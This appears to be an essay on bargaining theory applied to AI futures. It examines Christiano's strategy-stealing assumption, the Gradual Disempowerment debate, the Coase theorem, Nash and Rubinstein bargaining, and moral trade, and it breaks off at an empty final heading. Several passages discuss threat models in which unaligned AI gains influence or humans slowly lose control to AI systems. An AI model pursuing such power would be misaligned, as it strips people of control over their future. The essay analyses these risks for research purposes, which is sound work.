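# Bargaining and moral trade: can groups with secure resources buy shared outcomes?

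## The claim that secure resources can buy shared outcomes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their owners or users intend. Most of it is about how this could fail, but a smaller body of writing asks what happens if it succeeds and many groups with different goals each have capable AI working for them. Some of what these groups want is private, so two groups that disagree about how to live can each take their own land, wealth and computing power and live as they please. But they may also disagree about things that neither can have separately, such as the climate, the look of the night sky, and whether anyone, anywhere, may build a weapon that could kill everybody.

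A shared outcome is a state of the world that all groups live with and that nobody can split into private portions. A group's resource share is the fraction of all wealth, computing power and other resources that it controls.

One common view is that groups with secure shares of resources can settle shared outcomes by trading. A group that cares enough about the sky could pay the others to leave it alone, and they would accept if the payment was worth more to them than their own plans for it. Groups with different moral views could also trade concessions, each giving way where it cares less, and AI systems could do the negotiating. This view assumes that AI systems are loyal to their owners and that nobody loses their share to theft, conquest or slow decline. Both assumptions could easily be false, but granting them isolates the question of whether holding resources gives a group a say over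 the world everyone lives in.

### How a group keeps its share

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to think that groups with aligned AI could keep what they have. He imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The hope is that, in expectation, at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources then go to things that humans like. Christiano takes the reasoning from Jessica Taylor's work on coalitions in games where the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, there are 100 players of equal size and skill. By symmetry, each should end up with the same amount, which gives the humans 99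 per cent in total.

The argument depends on the phrase "as effectively", which rests on the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. By "flexible" he means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence, which they need to do because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

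The name comes from the mathematics of board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same winning strategy. That proof doesn't apply to Christiano's setting, where many players move at once. Taylor's theorems are also limited, since one covers only a very specific kind of game and another needs a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies. Christiano acknowledges that he has no clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a plausible default.

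Copying another group's strategy is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI has a good way to make money, an aligned one can do the same and put the proceeds into a different bank account. Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by working mainly with people who share their values, but this works better the more such people there are, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the other way round. In a parliament with obscure rules, a clever manoeuvre might favour one set of values when no equivalent exists for the rest. Christiano thinks copying may then work only at the level of whole groups, if they keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and he isn't sure it works even then.

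He then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concludes that it isn't really true but is close enough to act on. Several of the eleven put the share itself at risk. For instance, if the AI has a hundredth of all resources and uses all of it to influence the future, while humans use only a tenth of theirs, the AI puts in 1 unit against 9.9 and ends up with about a tenth of the influence instead of a hundredth. Assuming that shares are secure excludes such cases.

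One item on the list, which Christiano calls value-sensitive bargaining, still applies under the supposition. He doubts that powerful agents deciding what to do with the universe will each control a share of it and decide independently how to use it. They will have chances to trade, they may care about what others do with their shares, and they may be able to hurt one another. For example, a small minority could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets an equal share. He has no strong view on how serious this is, though he can imagine it being a big deal.

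### One night sky

In a comment under Christiano's post, Wei Dai wrote that people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two claims. The narrow claim is that human groups can capture their proportion of flexible influence. The broader one adds that the universe and human values are such that this much influence leads to an acceptable result. Dai thought that he and Christiano had both at times slid from one claim to the other, and wondered whether the two needed separate names.

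A simple case shows how far apart the claims can be. Groups A and B live under one night sky. A wants to fill it with satellites, which would be worth 60 to A. B would lose its view of the stars, at a cost to B of 100. The units are resources: 60 is the smallest payment for which A would willingly give up the satellites, and 100 is the largest payment B would make to keep the sky dark. (Numbers of this kind depend on wealth. A poorer B could love the stars just as much and be able to offer less for them.)

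A's satellites leave B's share of resources as secure as it was before the launch, but B is still worse off by 100. B can keep pace with A's good investments by making the same ones, but launching its own satellites would only fill the sky further. This would be true even if B owned 99 per cent of everything and A owned 1 per cent.

Christiano observes that a majority has more options than copying, since it can stop a minority from doing something bad. Societies handle many shared outcomes this way, by law. But prohibition is different from purchase. It requires a majority that agrees and can enforce its will, and it doesn't help B if B is the minority.

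An exact description of the purchase starts with the threat point, or disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If the law lets anyone launch satellites, A fills the sky when there is no deal, and the threat point is 60 for A and −100 for B. If launches instead need B's consent, the sky stays dark when there is no deal, and the threat point is zero for both. Only the law differs between the two cases, since preferences and technology are the same.

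| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky full of satellites | 60 | −100 | −40 |
| Sky dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A side payment is a transfer of resources from one party to another as part of a deal. Where launches are free, B might offer A a side payment to keep its satellites on the ground. The surplus is the parties' total gain from agreeing, compared with the threat point. A side payment doesn't change the two groups' total, which is −40 under a full sky and 0 under a dark one, so a deal that keeps the sky dark has a surplus of 40.

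An outcome is efficient if no change would make some party better off and none worse off. This is more permissive than the everyday sense of the word. If side payments were impossible, the full sky would be efficient, because darkening it would help B and hurt A. Once B can pay, the full sky is no longer efficient, because a dark sky plus a large enough payment leaves both groups better off. So whether an outcome is efficient depends partly on what the parties can offer each other. Efficiency is also separate from fairness, since a deal in which B gives A nearly the whole surplus is as efficient as one in which B keeps nearly all of it.

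### The reply as an argument

Christiano gives the optimistic view: "I expect groups of agents with diverse preferences to eventually approach efficient outcomes". His reason is that at an inefficient outcome there are changes that every agent would prefer. He grants that this is not obvious, "especially in light of bargaining failures". For him, the remaining question is which efficient outcome the world reaches, and he thinks that depends mostly on how much weight different preferences carry.

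The reason he gives is a reason to expect people to want the change. Whether they manage to bring it about is a further matter, and the aside about bargaining failures covers a lot of ground. Written out in full, the reply needs six premises:

1. Shares are secure. Each group keeps its resource share, and its AI systems do what it intends.
2. An outcome better for all exists. With side payments if necessary, some outcome leaves every group better off than it would be at the threat point.
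3. The parties can find it. They can learn enough about one another's wants, and about the options, to identify such an outcome without using up the surplus in the search.
4. They can agree on how to divide the surplus.
5. The agreement will hold. Each party does what it promised, even after the other has already delivered.
6. Everything at stake can be exchanged. For each thing a group stands to give up, there is some payment or concession that it would accept in return.

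If all six are true, the groups have used their secure resources to gain a say over a shared outcome, and each group prefers that outcome to what it would have had without a deal.

We can grant that shares are secure, but a better outcome is not guaranteed to exist. One does exist in the night-sky case when launches are free, and whenever the threat point is inefficient. But if the satellites are worth 120 to A, B's 100 can no longer cover what A would give up, and B lives under a sky full of satellites even though nobody has bargained badly. Under the reply, B can bid for a better outcome, but the bid may not be high enough. This seriously limits what "buying" can mean for a group with a small resource share and strong feelings.

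A deal that ought to happen can still fail if any of the other four premises is false. To push up the price, A might claim that its satellites are worth 95, and B might have no way to check. Each side might insist on most of the 40 until the launch date has passed. A might take the payment and launch a year later. Or B might think that the stars are not something one pays for, in which case the figure of 100 never described B accurately. Most of these failures can be partial. For example, an agreement that lasts fifty years and then collapses is still worth a lot to people who like stars.

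Christiano's post gives some reason for optimism about the mechanics of bargaining. It considers whether humans could coordinate as well as a unified bloc of AI systems, and suggests that they could hold lotteries to concentrate influence in fewer hands, striking bargains before anyone knows who will win. They could also divide the output of a joint venture equitably and then negotiate over its use, or let members vote to overrule certain uses. He thinks these arrangements are good enough that coordination won't be a big problem for people who want flexible influence. But he adds that many of them work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences, or who trust one another not to demand concessions in return for refraining from something terrible. A and B fit that description only in part, because they may trust each other but have different preferences about the sky.

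### Gradual disempowerment and the dispute over AI representatives

People also use a version of the reply against a much broader worry. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route by which humanity could lose its influence, in contrast with the abrupt AI takeover that safety researchers more often discuss. The economy, culture and states answer to people partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. They also answer to people because they need them, as firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, the need disappears, and the explicit controls weaken along with it. Gradual disempowerment is this slow loss of human influence over society as AI takes over the roles that made institutions depend on people. No AI system has to rebel for it to happen. (A peer-reviewed version of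 the paper, *Position* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.)

At the far end of the process, humans would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase from Kulveit and colleagues that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) highlights. Secure shares rule out the loss of resources by definition, and the question is whether they also rule out the loss of influence over outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes a similar distinction by Bales (2024) between domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. People with secure shares could be free from domination and well able to get what they want for themselves,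 and still have little say over the future of the world as a whole.

The paper set off a long argument online about whether loyal AI would be enough to prevent this. Several readers argued that it would, provided each AI system does what its owner intends and costs little more than an unaligned one. Owners of capital would then have AI representatives to manage their assets and press their interests, and because AI makes representation cheap, it could be very good and very detailed. Something like strategy-stealing would apply, and owners would keep roughly the fraction of influence they started with, to the extent that they save instead of consuming. The representatives would also give advice. Before a company or a government adopted a new structure, the people in charge could ask what would result, and choose something else if the answer was that they would lose control. On this account,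 people don't need to coordinate, because it is enough that shareholders, board members and politicians each want to keep their own power.

These readers worried about a few humans gaining enormous power over the rest, but they considered this a separate problem with its own remedies. One of them asked for a concrete story, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders or dictators. The request is fair, because the paper's scenarios are rather general.

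One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. The author gave the example of an arms race among local governments, each with its own highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or the more sophisticated ones might compete to be the first to commit irrevocably to a position, while governments with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated power-sharing deal for fear of later losing their power through it. The author was not certain about this. On this account, the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, which is an empirical question.

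A further argument on the side of Kulveit and colleagues is that corporations and states will have AI representatives too. Today a person who sues a large company has some hope of outthinking it, because humans do the company's thinking. A person with a cheap personal AI would have less hope against a company with the most expensive one. Corporate AI systems can also share information and act as one, whereas millions of personal systems serve people who want different things. On this argument, representatives help at the margin, but people also need something like a state built to empower its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates, systems that negotiate on behalf of one person or group, so the disagreement is over whether delegates would be enough.

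Others on the same side argued from competition. They imagined two teams of humans with AI, where only the more powerful team survives the week. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible. The other asks for the same, on condition that its humans stay in charge. The first team, which set no such condition, should win, but its humans will no longer be running it. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive.

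That critic is right once shares are secure, because the story needs a loser who loses everything. Secure shares change only part of a second analogy from the debate, in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of them have honest and able human advocates, but the monkeys can't produce wealth as the humans do, and companies and governments keep bidding for the land. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. With secure shares, the monkeys keep their index funds but can still lose the forest if other bidders want it more and can pay for it. Secure shares don't affect the arms race among local governments, which can continue even if every share is intact and every diplomat is loyal.

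The optimist who relied most on AI advice added that problems requiring coordination might be different, and a shared outcome that several groups want to influence is such a problem. In one example, also from the optimists, industry powered by nuclear fusion could, by default, grow until its heat boils the oceans, and anyone who stayed out of the boom might fall far behind. The commenter who raised this expected that protecting humans through such a period would not be very expensive, and was hopeful that the parties would coordinate. They might, but the same commenter accepted that humans might keep control through their AI representatives while most of the biosphere was physically destroyed. For anyone who cares about the oceans, that would be the night-sky case on a larger scale.

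Both sides relied on analogies and thought experiments and offered little evidence. One of the paper's authors reported that an attempt to run experiments on how AI systems bargain and find compromises had shrunk to almost nothing for lack of funding.

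## What bargaining theory promises: the Coase theorem and the Nash solution

Economic theory provides a more exact case for optimism than the analogies in that debate. The best-known part of this case is the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. It states that if bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by a harm will agree on an efficient arrangement, whichever of them the law favours at the start. The theorem doesn't determine how much anyone pays. The mathematician John Nash and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied this question, and their answers indicate how much a party's share of resources matters in a negotiation.

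### The same sky under two laws

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and destroy crops. A herd of three steers destroys $3 more in crops each year than a herd of two. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher keeps the third steer only if its meat is worth at least $3 more than its other costs. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer will pay up to $3 for the herd to stay at two. Keeping the third steer then means giving up that $3, so the steer costs the rancher as much as it did under the first law. The herd is therefore the same size under both laws.

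The night sky works the same way, as long as B has enough money. If A may launch its satellites freely, B pays A between 60 and 100 to keep them on the ground. If launches need B's consent, A would have to offer at least 100 for permission worth only 60 to it, so neither pays the other. The sky stays dark under both laws, but B is between 60 and 100 poorer under the first.

Coase also objected to the usual description of such cases, in which one party does the harm and the law has to restrain it. He argued that protecting the other party harms the first, so the real choice is which harm to allow. This view suits disputes between groups with different values, where neither side need be a wrongdoer, but it doesn't settle which side should pay.

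*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), a history of the idea, separates two claims in the original argument: that the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right (efficiency), and that they reach the same outcome whoever holds it (invariance). A group worried about the sky has more to gain from invariance. If invariance held in general, the group could lose every legal argument about launches and still pay to keep its view of the stars.

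### When B can pay only 50

Suppose that B has only 50 to spend and that the sky is all or nothing. B values the stars as much as before, and would refuse any offer below 100 if it held the right to a dark sky. If A may launch, B can't pay the 60 that A wants, so the sky fills with satellites. If launches need B's consent, A's 60 is less than the 100 B requires, so the sky stays dark. The law now determines what the sky looks like as well as who is richer. Both outcomes are efficient, because under each law the parties can't afford any deal that would leave one of them better off and neither worse off. The efficiency claim therefore still holds, but the invariance claim doesn't.

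The most that B can pay for a dark sky and the least it would accept to give one up are different quantities. They can lie far apart even for someone who isn't poor. Medema lists several reasons: money matters less to people the more they have, some things have few substitutes, and people often value what they already own more highly. The night sky has few substitutes. (If poverty also made B desperate for cash, its asking price might fall to 55, and A would then buy permission to launch. The sky would fill under both laws, so invariance would return, though hardly in a way that B would welcome.)

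Coase later thought that such effects of wealth were normally small enough to ignore, and he may well have been right about ranchers and farmers. As Medema explains, parties who bargain over money can borrow to pay for a deal, since the deal brings in more than it costs. But a dark sky brings in no income from which B could repay a loan. The invariance claim is therefore strongest for disputes between businesses, and weaker for outcomes that groups want for their own sake. The legal economist Steven Shavell, whom Medema quotes, thinks invariance is likely to hold at least approximately when the value at stake is small compared with the parties' assets, but for many of the shared outcomes people care most about, the value at stake is not small in this sense.

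Divorce is an example of a shared outcome. Both parents care about time with their children, and money may be a poor substitute for it. If the law requires both spouses to agree to a divorce, a spouse who wants to leave may have nothing to offer that would make up for the other's lost time with the children. Some couples therefore stay married who would divorce under a law that lets either spouse leave. According to the economic research that Medema reviews, the law affects which couples divorce unless one spouse can always compensate the other.

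Medema's own version of the theorem keeps both claims by stating what each requires. Efficiency requires rational parties and zero transaction costs. Invariance also requires that limited wealth not stop anyone from expressing how much they value something, and that preferences have a special form ("uniformly affine" utility), which roughly means that moving wealth between parties doesn't change which shared outcome is efficient. The case of the 50 violates the condition on limited wealth.

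Current versions of the reply also depend on who holds the rights at the start. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could lower transaction costs enough for such deals to replace much regulation. In his examples, a delivery truck's operator pays residents for its fumes, a developer has to find a price that every homeowner accepts, and a billionaire who wants a public beach to himself makes an offer to everyone he would shut out. In each case, the people who would be harmed hold the right. If the truck's operator held it instead, the parents of a child with asthma would have to pay the operator to use another street, and poor parents might not be able to. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes negotiation with equal votes regardless of wealth. That may well be the better method for those matters, but voting isn't a way of buying a shared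 outcome.

### What "costs nothing" has to cover

Coase called the assumption of costless dealing very unrealistic. To trade, people have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Coase pointed out that the costs of these steps, called transaction costs, are often high enough to prevent deals that would otherwise go through, and that the initial assignment of rights then affects how well the economy works. He cared about this point more than the negotiation result. According to Medema, that result took up 14 of the article's 44 pages, and a colleague, George Stigler, later named it a theorem.

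Economists have argued ever since over what counts as a transaction cost. If the term covers only paperwork and meetings, the theorem is false, because parties who can meet for free may still fail to agree. They can bluff about hidden valuations or fight over the gains until the chance has gone. The economist Robert Cooter contrasted Coase's theorem with a "Hobbes theorem", that people never agree on how to divide a surplus, and thought the case for it was perhaps as strong. If transaction costs include every cost of information, Coase's theorem is true, but only in a world where everyone already knows everything relevant about everyone else. Critics call this version a tautology. Medema replies that all provable theorems are tautologies and that this one is a useful benchmark for identifying what prevents a deal. He doesn't treat it as a prediction that people will reach one.

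Some economists accept that an outcome can be efficient however much negotiation costs. If the parties stop negotiating when further talks would cost more than they could gain, the outcome is efficient given those costs. By this definition, a sky full of satellites is efficient whenever negotiating over it would have cost more than 40, even though B is no better off.

With three or more parties, free negotiation can fail to produce a stable agreement. Medema retells an example from the economists Aivazian and Callen, in which two firms pollute and a third suffers the damage. The three together can earn $40,000. The two polluters alone can earn $15,000, the victim and the first polluter $31,000, and the victim and the second polluter $36,000. Suppose the law allows the pollution. A division of the $40,000 is stable only if each pair gets at least what it could earn without the remaining firm.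 Those three amounts add up to $82,000 and count every firm twice, so a stable division would need $41,000, which is $1,000 more than the three can earn. Under any agreement, some pair could therefore do better by leaving, and if bargaining is free, the firms can go on rearranging their alliances forever.

If the victim holds the right to clean air, the difficulty disappears, so it matters here who holds the right, even when no one is short of money. It is less clear how often the difficulty would arise. The economist Alex Robson later found that a stable agreement exists in five cases out of six if all payoffs are equally likely. Medema reports that Coase thought the firms would bind themselves with penalty clauses, and that another critic showed the example works only because the polluters gain by joining forces. The example is a reason to be wary of arguments that apply two-party results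 to a world of many groups with secure shares.

### Nash's division of the surplus

In one of his farming cases, Coase wrote that the payment would depend on how shrewdly the two neighbours bargained, but he didn't analyse it further. In the night-sky case, any payment between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal. Nash wanted a theory that would pick a single payment from a range like this.

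Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each of whom fully knows what the other wants. He represented their preferences by utilities, which are numbers chosen so that the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He then set down conditions, now known as axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet. In plain words they are:

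1. The agreement is efficient.
2. If the two parties are in exactly the same position, they gain equally.
3. The units in which each party's utility is measured make no difference. Counting A's gains in cents instead of dollars does not change the deal.
4. If the parties would choose some agreement from a long list of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the others.

Only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the threat point. This is the Nash bargaining solution, and in symbols it maximises

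(u<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>) × (u<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>),

where u is what a party gets from the agreement and d is what it gets at the threat point.

If A may launch freely and B pays A p to keep the sky dark, A gains p − 60 over the threat point and B gains 100 − p. A payment of 70 gives gains of 10 and 30, with a product of 300. A payment of 80 gives each side a gain of 20, and the product of 400 is the highest possible, so B pays 80 in the Nash solution. As Nash noted, the solution gives both sides equal profits whenever they value money at a steady rate and can pay each other freely.

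The proof shows why the solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The units can be chosen so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some gamble between it and the first agreement would have a larger product. So all the available agreements fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose gains never add up to more than 2. Parties choosing from the larger set would pick a gain of 1 each, by efficiency and symmetry. By the fourth axiom, they would still pick it when only the original options are available.

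Nash allowed agreements to include lotteries, so if B has only 50, it can buy a chance of a dark sky even though it can't afford one outright. Suppose B pays 50 and the satellites stay down with probability q. A then gains 50 − 60q and B gains 100q − 50. The product of these gains is largest when q is two thirds, where A gains 10 and B about 17. A group with a limited budget can therefore still have some influence, if the parties are willing to let a draw decide. The calculation assumes that losing its last unit of wealth hurts B no more than losing its first, which would be true of few real groups.

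Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That condition holds when launches need B's permission, but not under free launches, where A can fill the sky without B's consent. Calculating a payment of 80 in that case therefore means treating the full sky as a fixed default. If A could choose a worse default to raise the price, the choice of threat point would become part of the bargaining.

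### The fourth axiom and a rival rule

The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has drawn the most dispute. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, reports a long controversy over whether the alternatives really are irrelevant. Suppose B can pay at most 90. This rules out payments above 90, but 80 is still possible, so Nash's solution stays at 80. But A's largest possible gain has fallen from 40 to 30, and it seems odd that this should have no effect on what A can reasonably demand.

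In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms also singles out one solution. They kept efficiency, symmetry and indifference to units, but replaced independence with the requirement that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other side's largest possible gain stays the same. Nash's solution can violate this requirement. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

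With no limit on B's wealth, each side could hope for 40 and gets half of that, so the payment is again 80. With B's wealth limited to 90, and counting only deals that keep the sky dark for certain, A could hope for at most 30 and B for 40. Each then gets four sevenths of the most it could hope for, about 17 for A and 23 for B, and the payment falls to about 77. B pays less because the limit on its wealth reduces the most A could hope for. Under this rule, being somewhat poorer can improve a group's terms, as long as it can still afford the deal.

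The choice between the rules depends partly on their purpose. Kıbrıs distinguishes using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do from using it to recommend what an arbitrator should propose. An arbitrator might think it fair to count A's best hope. It is less obvious why a payment of 95 that nobody expected should affect what negotiators agree to. Either way, rationality alone doesn't determine the division, because two attractive lists of axioms lead to different deals.

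Kıbrıs notes that under both rules, a party gets better terms when its opponent is more averse to risk. In one example, a country negotiating to join the European Union bargains over the tariff it may charge on imports from the Union, on a scale from 0 to 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If both sides have the same attitude to risk, both rules give a tariff of 0.5. If the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff falls to 0.33 under Nash's rule and to 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A group for which failed talks would be a disaster is likely to be more cautious than its opponent, so it will tend to get worse terms.

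Dropping the symmetry axiom leads to a family of weighted Nash solutions. Each party has a weight for its bargaining power, the weights add up to 1, and each gain is raised to the power of its party's weight before the two are multiplied. In the night-sky case, the parties then divide the surplus of 40 in proportion to their weights. The axioms do not restrict where the weights come from.

### Offers, counter-offers and patience

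Axioms describe a good agreement but not how the parties reach it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) also derived his solution from a model of the negotiation itself, in which each player acts alone. The best-known later model of this type is Rubinstein's (1982).

Two players want to divide a pie. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the second player proposes in the next round, and they alternate until one accepts. Each player values a slice less the later it comes, and a discount factor measures how much less. A player with a discount factor of 0.95 values a slice one round later at 95 per cent of the same slice now. Each player knows both discount factors.

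Take a patient player with a factor of 0.95 and an impatient one with 0.90. Let x be the patient player's share when it makes the offer, and y the impatient player's share when that one does. The impatient player will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting a round and then making its own offer, which is 0.90y. The patient player offers exactly that, so 1 − x = 0.90y. By the same reasoning, when the impatient player proposes, 1 − y = 0.95x. Together these give

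x = (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.10 / 0.145,

or about 0.69. The patient player opens by asking for 69 per cent, and the other accepts at once.

If the impatient player opens instead, the patient one still gets about 66 per cent, so patience matters much more here than going first. In the night-sky case, where the surplus is 40, a patient A that opens would receive about 88 from B, while a patient B that opens would pay about 72. As the rounds become very short and waiting one round reduces the surplus's value very little, the advantage of going first disappears. Kıbrıs reports a later proof that the division then approaches Nash's solution. If one side remains more impatient per year than the other, the limit is a weighted solution that gives the patient side the larger weight, about 67 per cent in this example.

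The immediate agreement is encouraging for the reply, since no surplus is wasted on haggling, but the result is fragile. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on what both of them do in the meantime. If the players are patient enough, the model can have many equilibria, meaning patterns of play from which neither side gains by departing alone. Some are inefficient and involve delay, even though the players are rational and hide nothing from each other. Disputes over shared outcomes are often more like this than like splitting a pie, because A can keep launching satellites and B can keep lobbying for a ban while they talk.

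The advantage of going first is also fragile. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share, and the advantage passes to the player who moves second. A laboratory study, *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, found that rationality, learning and fairness all affected the outcome. The researchers could fit the data only by including a tendency to reject unequal offers. A group that relies on patience to get 69 per cent may therefore find that the other side would rather get nothing than accept.

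### What a share of 30 per cent buys

A resource share enters these models only indirectly, so a group with 30 per cent of the resources doesn't necessarily get 30 per cent of a shared outcome. The share can affect the threat point, if richer groups live better than poorer ones without a deal. It limits what a group can pay, and it may make the group more patient, because the group can live on its reserves while it waits. In the weighted version of Nash's solution, somebody might argue that richer groups should have larger weights, but that argument would have to come from outside the theory.

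To see how loose the connection is, suppose A and B own 1,000 between them. Satellites are worth 60 to A, and a dark sky is worth 100 to B regardless of B's wealth. The parties follow Nash's solution and may use a lottery.

| B's resource share | Most B can pay | If A may launch freely | If launches need B's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | B pays 30 for a 40% chance of a dark sky | Dark sky, no payment |
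| 5% | 50 | B pays 50 for a 67% chance of a dark sky | Dark sky, no payment |
| 30% | 300 | B pays 80 for a dark sky | Dark sky, no payment |

B gets the whole dark sky with 30 per cent of the wealth, and a much poorer B would too if it held the right. Giving B a weight of only 0.3 in the formula would raise the price from 80 to 88, but the sky would still be completely dark. But if the satellites were worth 120 to A and A could launch freely, B's 30 per cent would buy nothing.

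Buying outcomes also reduces the buyer's share. After paying 80, B owns 22 per cent. Two more purchases at that price would leave it with 60, too little for a fourth. B's share was secure throughout, in the sense used so far, because nobody took anything from it. A group that already holds the rights to the outcomes it cares about keeps both the outcomes and the money. For a group that cares about many outcomes, the starting rights could matter more than the size of its share.

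Of the reply's six premises, bargaining theory best supports the fourth, that the parties can agree on a division. Nash's solution offers them a principled one, and in Rubinstein's model self-interested players settle without delay. But both results assume that the parties know each other's preferences, which is most of the third premise, and that they carry out their agreement, which is the fifth. The Coase theorem needs the same two assumptions. Coase also stressed that trade can't begin until the law has settled who holds which right, so his argument assumes secure shares as well. Nash also assumed the second premise, that some outcome is better for all, since he considered only cases in which both parties could gain.

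Nash's definition of utility already includes the sixth premise, that everything at stake can be exchanged. He assumed that if someone prefers a first thing to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good to them as having the second for certain. Suppose B prefers a dark sky and a small payment to a dark sky alone, and a dark sky alone to a full one. Nash's assumption then requires that B would accept some small enough risk of losing the dark sky to get the payment. If B would refuse every such risk, however small, no utility function of Nash's kind describes B's preferences, and his formula gives no solution.

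## Moral trade between groups with different values

In the night-sky case, B buys a dark sky with money. Groups with different moral views can also offer each other changes in what they do. This can be less of a burden than paying money, because a concession that is minor for one side may matter a great deal to the other. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015) with a story about two friends.

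Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help poor people abroad. He doesn't think animals matter morally, though he enjoys many vegetarian dishes. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty. By giving up meat, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to people in poverty. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such causes and wouldn't have given 1 per cent just to help the poor. At a modest cost, she has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering.

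In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun-control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. If the two campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both like the anti-poverty charity Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000. The deal can still benefit both by their own lights if they disagree about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then regards the two political donations together as worth $500 to their own campaign. They should still prefer the deal if a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

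The shared outcome in this example is the gun law, and the deal barely changes the bill's chances of passing. Rebecca and Christopher only stop wasting money on the fight, whereas Victoria gets less of what she objects to.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In a pure moral trade, each party thinks, based on its own moral view, that the trade makes the world better or better fulfills its duties. Ord also counts mixed cases, such as Victoria paying a stranger with no interest in animals to give up meat. If B loves the stars for moral reasons and A only wants the money, the dark-sky deal is a mixed moral trade.

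### Ordinary trade, compromise and persuasion

Two charities might swap a car for a website redesign, and both directors might think the swap made the world better. Ord doesn't count this as moral trade, because the swap depends on the charities needing different things and would work just as well if they agreed about morality.

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, proposes a stricter test for moral trade: each party must care how the other behaves, and would be happiest if the other shared its view. Suppose a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Pelc treats this as ordinary trade, because neither minds what the other does on those days and each benefits from the other having different holy days. Yet the swap seems to meet Ord's definition, since their religious views make it possible. The cases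 that pass Pelc's test are harder for groups with secure shares, because a group in such a case can't get what it wants just by being left alone.

Moral trade also differs from splitting the difference, where the parties settle halfway between their positions on the disputed question. Rebecca and Christopher would split the difference if they accepted a bill half as strict as the one proposed. In a moral trade, the parties bring in something else that they both want or that one of them hardly minds giving up.

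Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values who compete for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. The gain depends on their values. If their values are linear, each further unit of resources is worth as much to them as the one before. Half of everything for certain is then worth the same as an even chance of everything, so an equal split saves them only what fighting would have used up or destroyed. To gain more, they have to find a better use for the resources than dividing them.

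Unlike persuasion, moral trade needn't change what either party believes. After the deal, Paul still thinks animals don't matter, and he may go back to eating meat if Victoria stops giving. Ord sees some overlap between trade and persuasion. On Aristotle's view, people become just by doing just things, so a year of vegetarian meals might make Paul more compassionate. Pelc, in *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, also reports evidence that trading may make political opponents more tolerant of each other. But Pelc thinks people who hold a moral view would rather live in a world where everyone shared it than in one where people disagreed but made every possible moral trade.

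### Trust, and what would have happened anyway

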